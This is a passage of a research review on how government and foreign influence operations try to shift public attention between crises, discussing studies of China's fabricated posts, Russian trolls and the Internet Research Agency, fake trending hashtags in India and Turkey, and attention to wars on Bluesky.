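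Social media data and surveys both help measure issue salience. Posts and shared links are evidence about attention, at least among people who post, while surveys that ask people to rate each issue separately are better evidence about importance. A researcher with only the tweets would conclude that the UK had lost more than half its interest in climate change, while one with only the ratings would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

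More coverage didn't reliably increase concern either. Newspaper coverage of climate change rose sharply in November 2021, when the UK hosted a large UN climate summit. Lampard and colleagues found no rise between October and December in concern about climate change or in how important people considered it. Concern was already high and had little room to rise, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which extra news stories made issues more important to people. The same limit may explain why the New Haven participants who watched stories about inflation did not change their views of its importance.

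### When one war follows another

Wars may affect concern differently, because they are more frightening than most news. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people, cites work finding that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, found the opposite pattern among 2,014 Ukrainians surveyed in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. Generally anxious people may report both a greater impact from the war and more worry about extreme weather.

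Experiments in countries not at war have also produced conflicting results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe one in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, and another in which the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. Both measured opinions on policy, which can change without people finding the issue more or less important.

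The most detailed evidence on how wars compete for attention comes from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) followed users through the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026. They used a language model to sort 91 million English-language posts by topic, then counted what each user reposted in four periods of about three months, two before the war and two after it began.

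Among users whose reposts about wars had mostly concerned Ukraine, nearly half switched to reposting mostly about Iran. Users could switch without reposting less about Ukraine, because the researchers classified them by each war's share of their reposts. A war dominated someone's profile if it made up at least 60% of their reposts about the three wars studied (Ukraine, Iran and Israel–Palestine). For example, someone who reposted 10 posts about Ukraine in the winter, then 10 about Ukraine and 20 about Iran in the spring, would count as having switched, because Iran made up 67% of the spring total.

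Shares of all reposts give a better idea of what Ukraine lost. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for 83,866 users who had an established interest in Ukraine and were active in all four periods:

| Topic | Autumn to winter, before the war | Winter to spring, when the war began | Spring to summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | −0.36 | −0.89 | +0.30 |
| Israel–Palestine | −0.72 | +0.77 | −0.31 |
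| Iran | +0.35 | +6.32 | −4.61 |
| Other politics | +0.67 | −7.95 | +0.29 |
| Non-political | +0.06 | +1.75 | +4.33 |

Ukraine's share of these users' reposts fell by 0.89 percentage points when the war with Iran began, but it had already been falling, and the share for other politics fell about nine times as much. Ukraine's loss could still be substantial if it made up only a few percent of their reposts to begin with. By the summer, 73% of the group had moved back towards their pre-war mix of topics.

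Israel–Palestine gained share along with Iran, probably because both conflicts involve Israel. People who reposted more about one war tended to repost more about the others. After adjusting for changes in other topics, each additional repost about Israel–Palestine was associated with about 2.2 more about Iran, and each additional repost about Ukraine with about 0.2 more. Some of the growth also came from users who had previously shown little interest in any of these wars. Other topics therefore lost share to the new war, but they did not lose one post for each post it gained.

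These results only partly support Zelensky's complaint that the Middle East was drawing attention away from Ukraine. They also suggest that the effect of a distraction depends on its topic. An operation that promoted stories about Iran to distract people from Gaza might increase attention to both. The Social Design Agency wanted Americans to turn from Ukraine to domestic issues, but on Bluesky a new foreign war mainly took share from the "other politics" category, which includes domestic issues.

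The Bluesky data show what happened after the war began, but Kalashi and colleagues could not establish that the war caused it, because everyone experienced the war at once and there was no comparison group. Counting reposts also misses people who only read, and Bluesky users are not typical of the public. A survey in which the same people rated the importance of Ukraine before and after 28 February 2026 would show whether concern fell too.

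Other evidence on recent wars is descriptive and can't show whether one war displaced another in public attention. *Areas of Concern and Support among the Austrian General Population* reports that 21.9% of respondents in spring 2022 named the war in Ukraine when asked an open question about their concerns. *Stressors related to the Covid-19 pandemic, climate change, and the Ukraine crisis* reports that, of the three crises, the war worried respondents to a German survey that year the most, but only worries related to Covid-19 had a sizeable link with symptoms of stress. People far from a war may therefore worry about it most while being more affected by something closer to them.

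*Crisis-induced differences in attention towards Ukraine in Twitter 2008-2023* (2026) tracked the word "Ukraine" in 28 languages. Kalashi and colleagues summarise its result as distinct increases around the invasions of 2014 and 2022. Both were large, real events, so the increases show how war affects attention without an influence operation.

Coverage also has little relation to the amount of fighting. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) divided the number of news articles about each of 22 countries by the number of conflict events recorded there. Iran had 12.12 articles per event, Ukraine 4.21, South Sudan 1.02 and Myanmar 0.29. Ukraine's figure is moderate only because its 1.1 million articles were divided by 266,664 events. The ratio counts every event equally, so a country with many small clashes will look neglected next to one with a few large attacks. But the ratios suggest that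 coverage of some wars is already too low to fall much further. The same may be true of Sudan, which had far less coverage than Gaza or Ukraine in the Media and Journalism Research Center's count.

### Less discussion without less concern

An influence operation might therefore reduce discussion of a crisis without reducing concern about it. The pandemic closed schools and dominated the news for months, yet people in the UK rated climate change as almost as serious as before. A network of fake accounts is unlikely to reduce concern more than the pandemic did.

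Concern about other crises may be less stable than this comparison suggests. Climate change has been in the news for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. People may more easily forget an epidemic or a foreign war they first heard of last month. The evidence that concern outlasts discussion is much weaker for wars.

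Even if concern about a crisis doesn't fall, a drop in discussion can matter when decision-makers respond to the discussion itself. Emergency aid is the clearest case, since the studies of donor governments and American disaster relief suggest that it depends partly on coverage. Private donors also need to hear about a flood before they can help its victims, however willing they are. Discussion also brings scrutiny, and members of Congress seemed to take advantage when natural disasters reduced that scrutiny.

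A drop in discussion of a subject should matter less for spending that a government has already committed for several years, since the money continues unless somebody acts to stop it. It may also matter less in an election, when candidates and interviewers can bring the subject up again and voters' existing concern about it can affect their choice.

Timing matters because discussion often recovers. The number of links about climate change on Facebook briefly rose again during the wildfires of autumn 2020, and Kalashi and colleagues cite a study of 13.5 million tweets in which attention to climate change recovered towards its pre-pandemic level. An operation that reduced discussion of Ukraine for two weeks would probably achieve little in most months, but in the two weeks before a close vote on military aid, it might reduce the number of constituents who call their representatives. Representatives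 who judge public concern by the number of calls could then conclude that voters had lost interest, even if a poll would show that they had not.

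## Government and party campaigns aimed at domestic audiences

In August 2014, an earthquake killed or injured thousands of people in the Chinese province of Yunnan. Within hours, Chinese media were full of stories about an internet celebrity who had apparently confessed to gambling and prostitution, and the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore the scandal. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) describes the coverage as an organised effort to distract people from the earthquake and the government's poor preparation for it. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since a celebrity scandal would get attention in any week. But a government that controls its domestic media is probably better placed than anyone else to push a disaster out of public view.

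### The Zhanggong archive

Many people have long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as 2 million people to pose as ordinary citizens online. These writers are called the "50 cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that they hardly argue at all, although most journalists and many scholars had thought that they argued with the government's critics.

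The evidence comes from Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the district's Internet Propaganda Office. Government workers had been sending copies of their posts to the office to show they had completed their assignments. From 2,341 emails, King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts. More than 200 government agencies, including the sports bureau, the tax bureau and the district court, wrote 99.3% of them. The researchers found no sign that bots wrote any of the posts, or that the writers got extra pay.

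They then sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand. None of the 200 taunted foreign countries or argued about a controversial issue. If even 5% of the whole archive had done so, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. Using a statistical method, they estimated that about 80% of posts in the full archive were cheerleading, which included patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. One post reads "Way to go Ganzhou", referring to the city that includes Zhanggong. About another 14% praised officials and policies, or made mild suggestions, without arguing with anyone.

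King and colleagues checked whether workers had reported only their cheerful posts to the office. They downloaded 167,977 posts from 498 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, that were named in the emails. About 51% of the posts were cheerleading and 6% were argumentative. They also looked at accounts that probably did the same work in 100 randomly chosen counties elsewhere in China, where 64% of posts were cheerleading and about 8% argued or taunted.

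Chinese internet users seem to be poor at recognising members of the 50 cent party. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom others had accused of belonging to it, and found that 65% were argumentative or taunting.

### From one district to 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimated that government workers across China wrote about 448 million such posts in 2013. They scaled up from Zhanggong in several steps:

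| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the archive over one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All such posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
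| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The second row corrects for posts missing from the archive. The researchers found 1,031 Weibo accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for this work, and the leaked emails covered 202 of them. Each account had commented on or forwarded a post from the district government's page and had no more than 10 followers. Ordinary people who rarely used Weibo could also meet these criteria, so the researchers messaged similar accounts around the country and asked whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. About 59% of those who answered said yes, compared with 57% of known writers from the archive and 19% of other Weibo users. Only 6.5% of accounts replied, but the similarity between the first two figures suggests that the criteria work fairly well.

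The calculation puts the number of internet users in Jiangxi at 20.05 million in one step and 14.68 million in the next. Using the same figure in both steps would give about 328 million posts a year. Zhanggong may also be unusual, because it was part of an early Communist base and has a strong revolutionary tradition. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the government produces hundreds of millions of posts a year, but it is not good evidence for any particular number.

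That is still a small share of Chinese social media. By King and colleagues' estimate, about 212 million of the posts appeared on commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts in total. This works out at about 1 post in 380. (The paper gives 1 in 178, but that figure divides the 80 billion by all 448 million posts, including those on government websites.)

### Inferring distraction from content and timing

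King and colleagues inferred that the posts were meant to distract people, because they changed the subject and came in bursts. One burst followed riots in Shanshan, in the far western region of Xinjiang. At 5:30 p.m., the Zhanggong office sent an email that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and identified the riots as a terrorist incident. By 8 p.m., it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. Another burst came immediately after a railway explosion in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, with 3,500 posts on subjects such as good governance and people's livelihoods. The office also instructed workers to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events".

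The Shanshan emails are strong evidence of intent, but most of the archive is more ambiguous. The bursts after Shanshan and Urumqi contain about 4,600 posts, roughly a tenth of the total. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came at the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honour their dead. King and colleagues point out that officials fear protests at Qingming and during political meetings, when some of the other bursts occurred. But a propaganda office would probably praise martyrs at Qingming even if it had nothing to distract people from. The researchers accept that some posts may be routine propaganda.

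They also did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone, writing that they are "not able to quantify how distracting these posts are". Their figures suggest that the bursts were too small to drown out other topics nationwide. The burst after Shanshan contained 1,100 posts. Scaled up the same way as the annual total, that would be about 16 million posts nationwide, of which perhaps 7.7 million would appear on commercial sites. If those 7.7 million all appeared on one day, they would make up about 3.5% of that day's posts. The posts could have had more effect if workers placed them under popular posts about the riots, but the study doesn't show what users saw there.

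King and colleagues think the government tolerates a lot of criticism online but tries to stop discussions that could bring crowds onto the streets. It may therefore not have wanted people to consider the riots less important. Such a campaign could succeed without changing how citizens rank the country's problems.

### Friction and flooding

In *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, Roberts (2014) describes three methods of controlling information online. Fear deters people with the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, for example by blocking a foreign website that people can still open with special software. Flooding buries a topic under other posts. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, Roberts explained that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

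Good evidence suggests that friction works. A survey in Roberts's later book, *Censored*, found that only 5% of respondents had ever bypassed the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign sites in China. Most of the others said they didn't know how or had no reason to, and few mentioned fear. According to the Social Science Research Council, Roberts concludes that much of Chinese censorship diverts people's attention simply by making them spend time and money. UCI Law's *Fear or Friction* describes an experiment in which Roberts made Chinese social media users aware of censorship, to find out whether fear or friction does more to slow the spread of information. The experiment did not test flooding.

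There is much less evidence on the effects of flooding. Zhang and Liu (2025) note in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* that researchers know little about whether changing the content and style of digital propaganda gets more people to see it.

The most direct evidence comes from Russia. In *Dictators in the Spotlight*, Sobolev (2019) studied paid pro-government commentators on LiveJournal, a blogging site popular with the Russian opposition. In March 2015, the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta published a leaked list of about 700 of their accounts. Sobolev used the list to find discussions the commentators had joined in 2014 and early 2015, including about 12,000 on political conflicts such as the war in Ukraine and 8,000 on Russia's economic crisis.

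One of these discussions began when an Orthodox cleric complained that Russia's ban on European food would leave believers without olives during Lent. One of the paid commentators replied that Crimea, which Russia had recently annexed, was a perfect place to grow olives. Getting other users to talk about olive farming would divert the discussion from the effects of the ban, and getting them to talk about the benefits of annexing Crimea would also promote the government's agenda.

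Sobolev measured both outcomes as follows:

1. Find the first comment by a paid account and remove all comments by paid accounts.
2. Group the remaining comments into 30-minute periods before and after that moment.
3. Use a statistical model that sorts texts by the words they contain to estimate how much of each period was about each topic.
4. Estimate the trend before the paid commentator arrived and the trend afterwards, and measure the gap between the two at the moment of arrival.

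In the political discussions, the share of the topic Sobolev classed as anti-government fell by 15 percentage points, while the pro-government topic gained only about 1 point. Sobolev detected no effect in the economic discussions. The paid commentators could therefore get people to stop discussing a subject but could hardly get them to discuss the one the government preferred. When Sobolev repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen ordinary user in place of the paid commentator, the topics did not change.

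This is some of the best evidence that an influence operation can reduce discussion of a crisis, because the "anti-government" topic was really the war. The words that defined it included "war", "Donbas" and "Boeing", the last presumably referring to the Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The difference between the war and the economy also fits the earlier finding that the media have more influence on issues people don't experience directly. The rouble had lost half its value, and Russians could see the effect on prices for themselves.

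The result depends on the assumption that paid commentators arrived at effectively random moments. If they tended to join just as a discussion was about to move on, the estimated effect would include changes that would have happened anyway. Some users may also have stopped discussing the war only because they were arguing with the commentator. Sobolev measured only what participants wrote, so the study does not show what the much larger number of silent readers noticed or whether anyone came to think the war less important.

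Governments can also reduce discussion of a topic by addressing it directly. In *Wedging and Chilling*, Gao and Zhang (2025) studied a food safety scandal at a school in Chengdu, China, in March 2019. After several days of anger on Weibo, official media reported that investigators had found the claims false. Gao and Zhang compared posts from just before and just after 11:00 a.m. on 17 March, when the rebuttal started to spread widely. In this regression-discontinuity design, a sudden jump in what people wrote must be due to the rebuttal if nothing else changed at that moment.

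Gao and Zhang scored each post or comment from 0 to 4 for efforts to spread the story, such as reposting, tagging it or asking others to pay attention. The average score fell by 0.062, or almost half. Political attitudes and beliefs about the facts did not change significantly. Only critics of the government clearly reduced their sharing, which they attribute to fear of contradicting the official line and a sense that other people had accepted it.

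The comparison is weaker than the design suggests because many of the later comments appeared under posts that carried the rebuttal, so users were reacting to different material before and after 11:00. It also leaves out anyone who dropped the subject completely, since they left no later post to analyse. But the result supports the broader point that a government can make people share less about an issue without changing what they believe about it.

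### Leaders and state media that change the subject

Leaders in democracies can't order the press to drop a story, but they can try to draw its attention to another one. In late 2016, around the time Donald Trump agreed to pay $25 million to settle lawsuits against Trump University, he repeatedly attacked the cast of a Broadway play on Twitter. People searched Google far more for the play than for the settlement. The play might have attracted more searches even without his tweets, so Lewandowsky and colleagues looked for a regular pattern.

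They studied the first two years of Trump's first term, when the special prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating possible links between the Trump campaign and Russia. For each day, they counted mentions of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the New York Times and in the headlines of ABC's evening news. They also counted how often Trump tweeted the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", which they used to represent his favourite topics.

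On days with more coverage of the investigation, Trump tweeted more about these topics. Each extra ABC headline was associated with about 0.2 extra mentions in his tweets. More of these tweets were followed by less coverage of the investigation the next day. Each extra mention was associated with about 0.4 fewer uses of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the New York Times and 0.04 fewer ABC headlines. The researchers found no such pattern for topics that posed no political risk to Trump, such as Brexit.

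Even if the tweets caused the fall in coverage, the diversion barely offset the bad news. One extra ABC headline was associated with 0.213 extra mentions, and each mention with 0.038 fewer headlines the next day. Multiplying these gives about 0.008, so 100 extra headlines would have prompted enough tweets to remove only about one. The second link is also uncertain. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in each outlet, and passed it only when the researchers averaged the two. Trump's other actions could also explain the fall in coverage. If he tweeted about China while preparing new tariffs, the tariffs could have taken space from the Mueller story even without the tweets.

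State-controlled outlets can change the subject more directly, but the evidence that Russian outlets do so to hide economic trouble is mixed. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* linked falls in the Russian stock market to more coverage of the United States in the newspaper Izvestia. The link appeared in monthly data but not in quarterly or yearly data. The researchers had expected this, because each month's coverage depended mostly on the previous month's. If editors were trying to distract readers, the effort was too brief to affect Izvestia's coverage over a whole quarter.

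Eichel, Lapesa and Schulte im Walde (2022), in *Investigating Independence vs. Control*, looked for the same behaviour on the Russian social network VK. They compared the Russian stock index with 14,910 posts from early 2018 by two state-controlled outlets, RT and TASS, and two independent ones, RBC and Meduza. State control did not help to predict an outlet's coverage. Both groups posted more about the Near East when the market fell, although the independent outlets had no obvious reason to protect the government. Results for Ukraine were mixed in both groups.

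Eichel and colleagues see signs of deliberate distraction in these data. But the similarity between the two groups points at least as much to ordinary news, since a crisis in the Near East can both move Russian share prices and give every outlet something to report. The data cover less than eight weeks, which is too short to separate the two explanations.

### Manufactured trends

Twitter (now X) shows users a list of "trending" topics that are suddenly popular in their country. Everyone in a region could see the same list, so a campaign that got onto it could reach people who didn't follow any of its accounts. Some parties and businesses have therefore faked popularity to get their topics onto the list.

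In India, the campaigns relied on real volunteers. For *Trend Alert*, Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021) joined more than 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) before the 2019 general election. They found 75 campaigns in which organisers told members to post a particular hashtag on Twitter at a set time and gave them a document of ready-made tweets to copy.

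One campaign promoted a hashtag that praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi as strong, and asked supporters to start tweeting at 9 a.m. on 19 March. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of the ready-made tweets. By 9:30, the hashtag had reached 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, where it trended for eight hours. It reached 46,000 tweets that day, although only 416 users had posted the ready-made ones. Of the 75 campaigns, 62 trended nationally on the planned day.

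In Turkey, the campaigns mostly used hijacked accounts. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how sellers of fake trends made thousands of accounts tweet the same keyword within a few minutes. Each tweet surrounded the keyword with random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted the tweets, often before the keyword reached the trending list, but Twitter's system still counted them because it did not check for deletions. The owners of the hijacked accounts were unlikely to notice, and anyone who clicked on the trend found an almost empty page that the customer could fill with tweets.

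Elmas and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacks put their keyword on the trending list. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five each day. They also lasted longer than other trends in the top 10, with a median of 105 minutes compared with 60.

Getting onto the list did not guarantee that anyone would talk about the topic. An advertisement for a café drew no tweets except those from the hijacked accounts. A slogan for a candidate in the Istanbul mayoral election spread after popular users adopted it. Another fake trend, which meant "Syrians get out", is especially relevant because a few minutes of automated posting started a national controversy about refugees, a real crisis. But many Turks may already have been angry about refugees, which could explain why this trend spread and the café's did not.

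*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) measured how much discussion the trending list itself added, using 418 of the Turkish hashtags and the 75 Indian ones. This is normally very hard to measure, because an event such as an earthquake would get people talking even if it didn't trend. Organisers had invented these hashtags, so no outside event could explain a sudden rise in their use. The researchers removed the campaigns' own tweets, then looked at users who tweeted a hashtag that nobody they followed had tweeted. These users had probably found it on the trending list.

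New tweets from such users rose by 60% to 130% within five minutes of a hashtag appearing on the list. That was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect faded quickly. If the effect had lasted for all eight hours that the Modi hashtag trended, it would have added 480 tweets, about 1% of that day's total. The true effect may be larger, because the method excludes anyone who followed an account that had already used the hashtag. In India, that excluded millions of people who followed the BJP's official accounts.

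The list did help campaigns reach new people. Users who seemed to have found a hashtag through the list were less active and had fewer connections than those who probably saw it through accounts they followed. The first group also introduced the hashtag to about 40% of their followers on average, compared with 20% for the second group, because fewer of their followers had already seen it.

*Quantifying Agenda Setting Effects on Twitter and Digital Media*, an earlier thesis by Schlessinger, found little sign that the BJP volunteers' copied tweets were popular. The most retweeted posts under the hashtags came from people outside the coordinated campaign and differed in meaning from the ready-made tweets. So the campaign's topic could spread even when its own messages didn't, much as the American experiment with small news outlets mostly increased discussion of the wider policy area. Jakesch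 and colleagues add that other media picked up some of the stories the campaigns promoted, and this coverage could have reached far more people than the list did.

None of these studies measured whether a fake trend made an issue more important to the public. People who see a topic on the list but never tweet about it don't appear in the data. They may still be affected, since in earlier experiments people rated some issues as more important after seeing them in a trending list or learning that they were popular on Twitter. A survey could test this directly by randomly showing users a real or an altered list, then asking them to rate the importance of several crises.

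### What control at home adds

The greatest advantage of a government at home is that it can remove material as well as add it. Linvill and Warren's model, in which an idea's prominence is its share of everything on the agenda, shows how much this matters. Suppose again that a war has a strength of 50 on an agenda with a total strength of 100:

| Invented scenario | Strength of the war | Strength of everything else | War's prominence |
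|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Flooding adds 10 to other topics | 50 | 60 | 45% |
| Censors remove four fifths of the war material | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Censorship and flooding together | 10 | 60 | 14% |

Most of the fall comes from censorship. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that foreign operators wouldn't match China's results by copying only its posting operation. If the government did arrange the Yunnan scandal, it did so with state-controlled media that could promote one story and neglect another. Censorship can fail, though. King and colleagues cite earlier work by Roberts suggesting that it angers people, and flooding lets the government use less of it.

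Controlling the platform also protects the operators. More than half of the fabricated Chinese posts appeared on government websites, where moderators were unlikely to delete them. The Social Design Agency expected Western platforms' spam filters to keep removing its accounts. A foreign operation can use AI to replace the posts cheaply, but it still has to rebuild its audience each time it loses accounts.

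Leaders and large parties have an audience before a campaign starts. Newspapers follow what a president posts because it may become policy. In India, Schlessinger and colleagues found that hashtags spread mainly between connected users, many of whom followed BJP politicians with millions of followers. By contrast, Russian accounts posing as Americans had to build their followings from nothing.

A government can also make its own citizens nervous about discussing a topic. When officials in Chengdu declared the food story false, critics had reason to worry about what would happen to people who kept spreading it. The same denial from an anonymous account abroad would not carry that threat.

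Foreign governments have some ways around these limits. Schlessinger's thesis traced quotations from one news outlet to another and found that Russian state media had some influence on which topics and speakers other outlets covered, but little on the positions they took. Most of that influence stayed within a group of Russian state outlets that repeated one another. A foreign operator could also buy a fake trend, since the Turkish sellers advertised openly and were easy to find through a web search. One purchase would put a topic on the trending list for an hour or two, and the Turkish examples suggest that it would work best with a subject people are already angry about.

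## Russia's Internet Research Agency and the American news agenda

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St. Petersburg that paid people to run fake social media accounts. It began targeting the United States around 2014, without any of the advantages a government has at home. In February 2018, the US Justice Department charged 13 Russians over interference in the 2016 presidential election, in which the company played a central part. Researchers know more about it than about most foreign operations because Twitter identified thousands of its accounts and released their tweets. They have measured what the agency posted, how many people could have seen it and how often journalists quoted it, but have done much less to find out whether it changed which issues Americans thought important.

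### Five kinds of account

Linvill and Warren, in *Troll Factories*, sorted 1,133 of the agency's English-language accounts by what they posted between June 2015 and December 2017:

| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right troll | 617 | 663,740 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Donald Trump |
| Left troll | 230 | 405,549 | Messages about race, gender and religion, attacks on Hillary Clinton |
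| News feed | 54 | 567,846 | Mostly headlines from real local news outlets |
| Hashtag gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Twitter word games, some with political jokes |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | An invented outbreak of food poisoning |

The left and right trolls usually tried to change salience and opinion together. For example, one account that imitated Black Lives Matter activists wrote that Clinton cared only about votes, in a post that drew attention to race and attacked her.

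Around Thanksgiving 2015, the fearmongers tried to create a crisis from nothing by claiming that turkeys from Koch Foods had given Walmart customers salmonella. Linvill and Warren don't report whether anyone outside the agency took notice. A journalist could easily have checked the story with Koch Foods or a health department. The story made up only about 0.5% of the tweets in the table.

The news feeds are the clearest attempt to change which issues people paid attention to. They were about 5% of the accounts but produced 30% of the tweets, under names such as @TodayPittsburgh and @OnlineMemphis. Most of them shared true local stories, such as a Kansas county's new income from an oil well, and took no position. They could still mislead people about how common crime was by choosing which true stories to share.

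### True stories chosen for unrest

In *Inauthentic Newsfeeds and Agenda Setting in a Coordinated Inauthentic Information Operation*, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues tested whether the feeds chose stories in this way. They compared 267,745 tweets from 38 of the local feeds with 1.13 million from the real outlets whose stories the feeds had copied, all posted between December 2015 and December 2016. The researchers labelled 1,000 of the tweets by hand, according to whether each was likely to make a group of people dissatisfied or agitated, and trained a program to label the rest. They compared each feed with the real outlets in the same city and month, so a crime wave in one city could not explain the difference between them.

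Over the whole period, the fake feeds' tweets had 34% higher odds of depicting unrest than real outlets' tweets. The odds were about 10% higher before August 2016 and about 100% higher from then on. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling them does not double the share of tweets. In a hypothetical case where 30% of a real outlet's tweets depicted unrest, doubled odds would give a share of about 46%. The measured gap in the share of tweets depicting unrest was 14 percentage points from August 2016 on.

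The feeds put extra emphasis on problems that people cause. Their tweets had 24% higher odds of mentioning danger to a particular group, such as a race or religion, and 19% higher odds of mentioning crime. The odds of mentioning storms, accidents and similar events were 16% lower. The feeds' total output fell as the share about unrest rose, so the agency seems to have shifted the emphasis mainly by leaving out harmless stories.

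Real local outlets also use crime stories to attract an audience, so the agency may have had the same commercial motive. Ehrett and colleagues think this unlikely, because the jump came only three months before the election and an outlet that wanted followers would have started much earlier. The political explanation has weaknesses too. The feeds were not reliably more skewed in swing states, and in six of the 33 cities with data from August onwards they depicted no more unrest than the real outlets did. The labels were also loose, and the researchers' examples of danger to a group include a tweet asking whether parents should watch a presidential debate with their children. If the fake feeds simply carried more election news than the real outlets, some of the extra "unrest" could be ordinary politics.

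Ehrett and colleagues did not test whether the feeds affected readers. The experiments on invented newspapers and altered newscasts make an effect plausible, but people who followed @TodayPittsburgh saw its headlines among everything else on Twitter.

### Whether the agency led conversations

If the agency changed what Americans discussed, its accounts should often have raised a subject before other people did. Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues (2022), in *Leaders or Followers*, looked for this in more than 38 million tweets from 2016 and 2017. The tweets came from 3,613 agency accounts, 976 journalists, 526 members of Congress and 71,128 politically interested members of the public. The method had four steps:

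1. For every hour, count how many people in each group had used a given word in the previous 24 hours.
2. Find the three sharpest rises in each group's use of the word.
3. If one group's rise came up to four days before another's, call the first group the leader and the second the follower.
4. Sort the words into topics and calculate how often each group led.

The agency led about 35% of the time on the election, its best topic, but less than 5% of the time on military subjects. It tweeted a lot about violent attacks but rarely led on them. Compared with journalists alone, it was usually first on the election, climate change, health policy and entertainment, and usually later on the economy, technology and gun policy. On every topic, it was behind ordinary users at least as often as it was ahead of them.

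Even the 35% may reflect little more than chance. The agency produced about 28% of all the sharp rises, and a rough calculation from the four groups' totals suggests that it would have come first about a third of the time if the timing were random. This benchmark is approximate because the mix of groups differed between topics, but the results for military subjects are far below it. Wars and attacks usually begin with an event that nobody on Twitter controls, and the agency had to react to them like everyone else.

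Coming first is also weak evidence of influence. The agency's use of the word "march" jumped on 19 January 2017, and 1,860 members of the public used the word over the next four days. The Women's March took place on 21 January, and those people would have tweeted about it anyway. Balasubramanian and colleagues accept that the order of events can't show what caused them.

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *Disinformation Warfare*, tried to estimate how many posts the agency's accounts actually caused. They took links that the accounts had posted and recorded every appearance of the same links in four places: the agency's accounts, the rest of Twitter, Reddit, and the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They then fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

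rate of new posts = background rate + a temporary increase after each earlier post

The background rate covers people who find a link on their own, for example by reading the original article. If posts on Reddit tend to cluster soon after posts by the agency, the model attributes some of them to the agency. It estimates a weight for each pair of groups. A weight of 0.05 from the agency to Reddit, for example, would mean that 100 posts by the agency led directly to five on Reddit.

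By this estimate, the agency caused 0.01% of the posts of these links on Twitter, 0.62% on Reddit and 0.93% on the 4chan board. The Twitter data contained about 1.5 million such posts, so 0.01% is roughly 150. The agency's own accounts posted links 1,461 times in the same data.

Zannettou and colleagues found one exception, links to the Russian state outlet RT. The agency's share of these posts on Twitter was roughly 2.4%, about four times its share for other news sites. But the data contained only 19 RT links, which other Twitter users had posted 118 times. That share is about three tweets, too few to show that the agency was good at promoting RT.

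The other estimates are uncertain too. The researchers had only 27,000 of the agency's tweets, from a 1% sample of Twitter, so they missed most of what it posted. They also followed only links, and almost half of the agency's tweets had none. A shared cause, such as a bombing that sent everyone to the same article, could instead have made the estimates too high.

### Quotation in the press

An operation that rarely starts a conversation can still reach a large audience if journalists repeat what it says, but the agency often repeated what journalists said. Jonathan Albright analyzed more than 36,000 of its tweets and found that it relied heavily on stories from major American outlets, according to the Benton Institute's *Russia used mainstream media to manipulate American voters*. When the agency and a newspaper covered the same subject, the newspaper may therefore have been first. Yin, Roscher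 and colleagues (2018) found in *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll* that the agency's accounts shared 50% more junk news than typical Twitter users. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because typical users may share very little junk news.

Journalists quoted the agency, usually without knowing it. In *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Lukito, Suk and colleagues found that American news media presented its tweets as typical of public sentiment. For *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), Lukito, Wells and colleagues searched 33 popular outlets for the agency's 100 most retweeted accounts, from January 2015 to September 2017. They found 116 articles that used the agency's tweets, with at least one in 32 of the 33 outlets.

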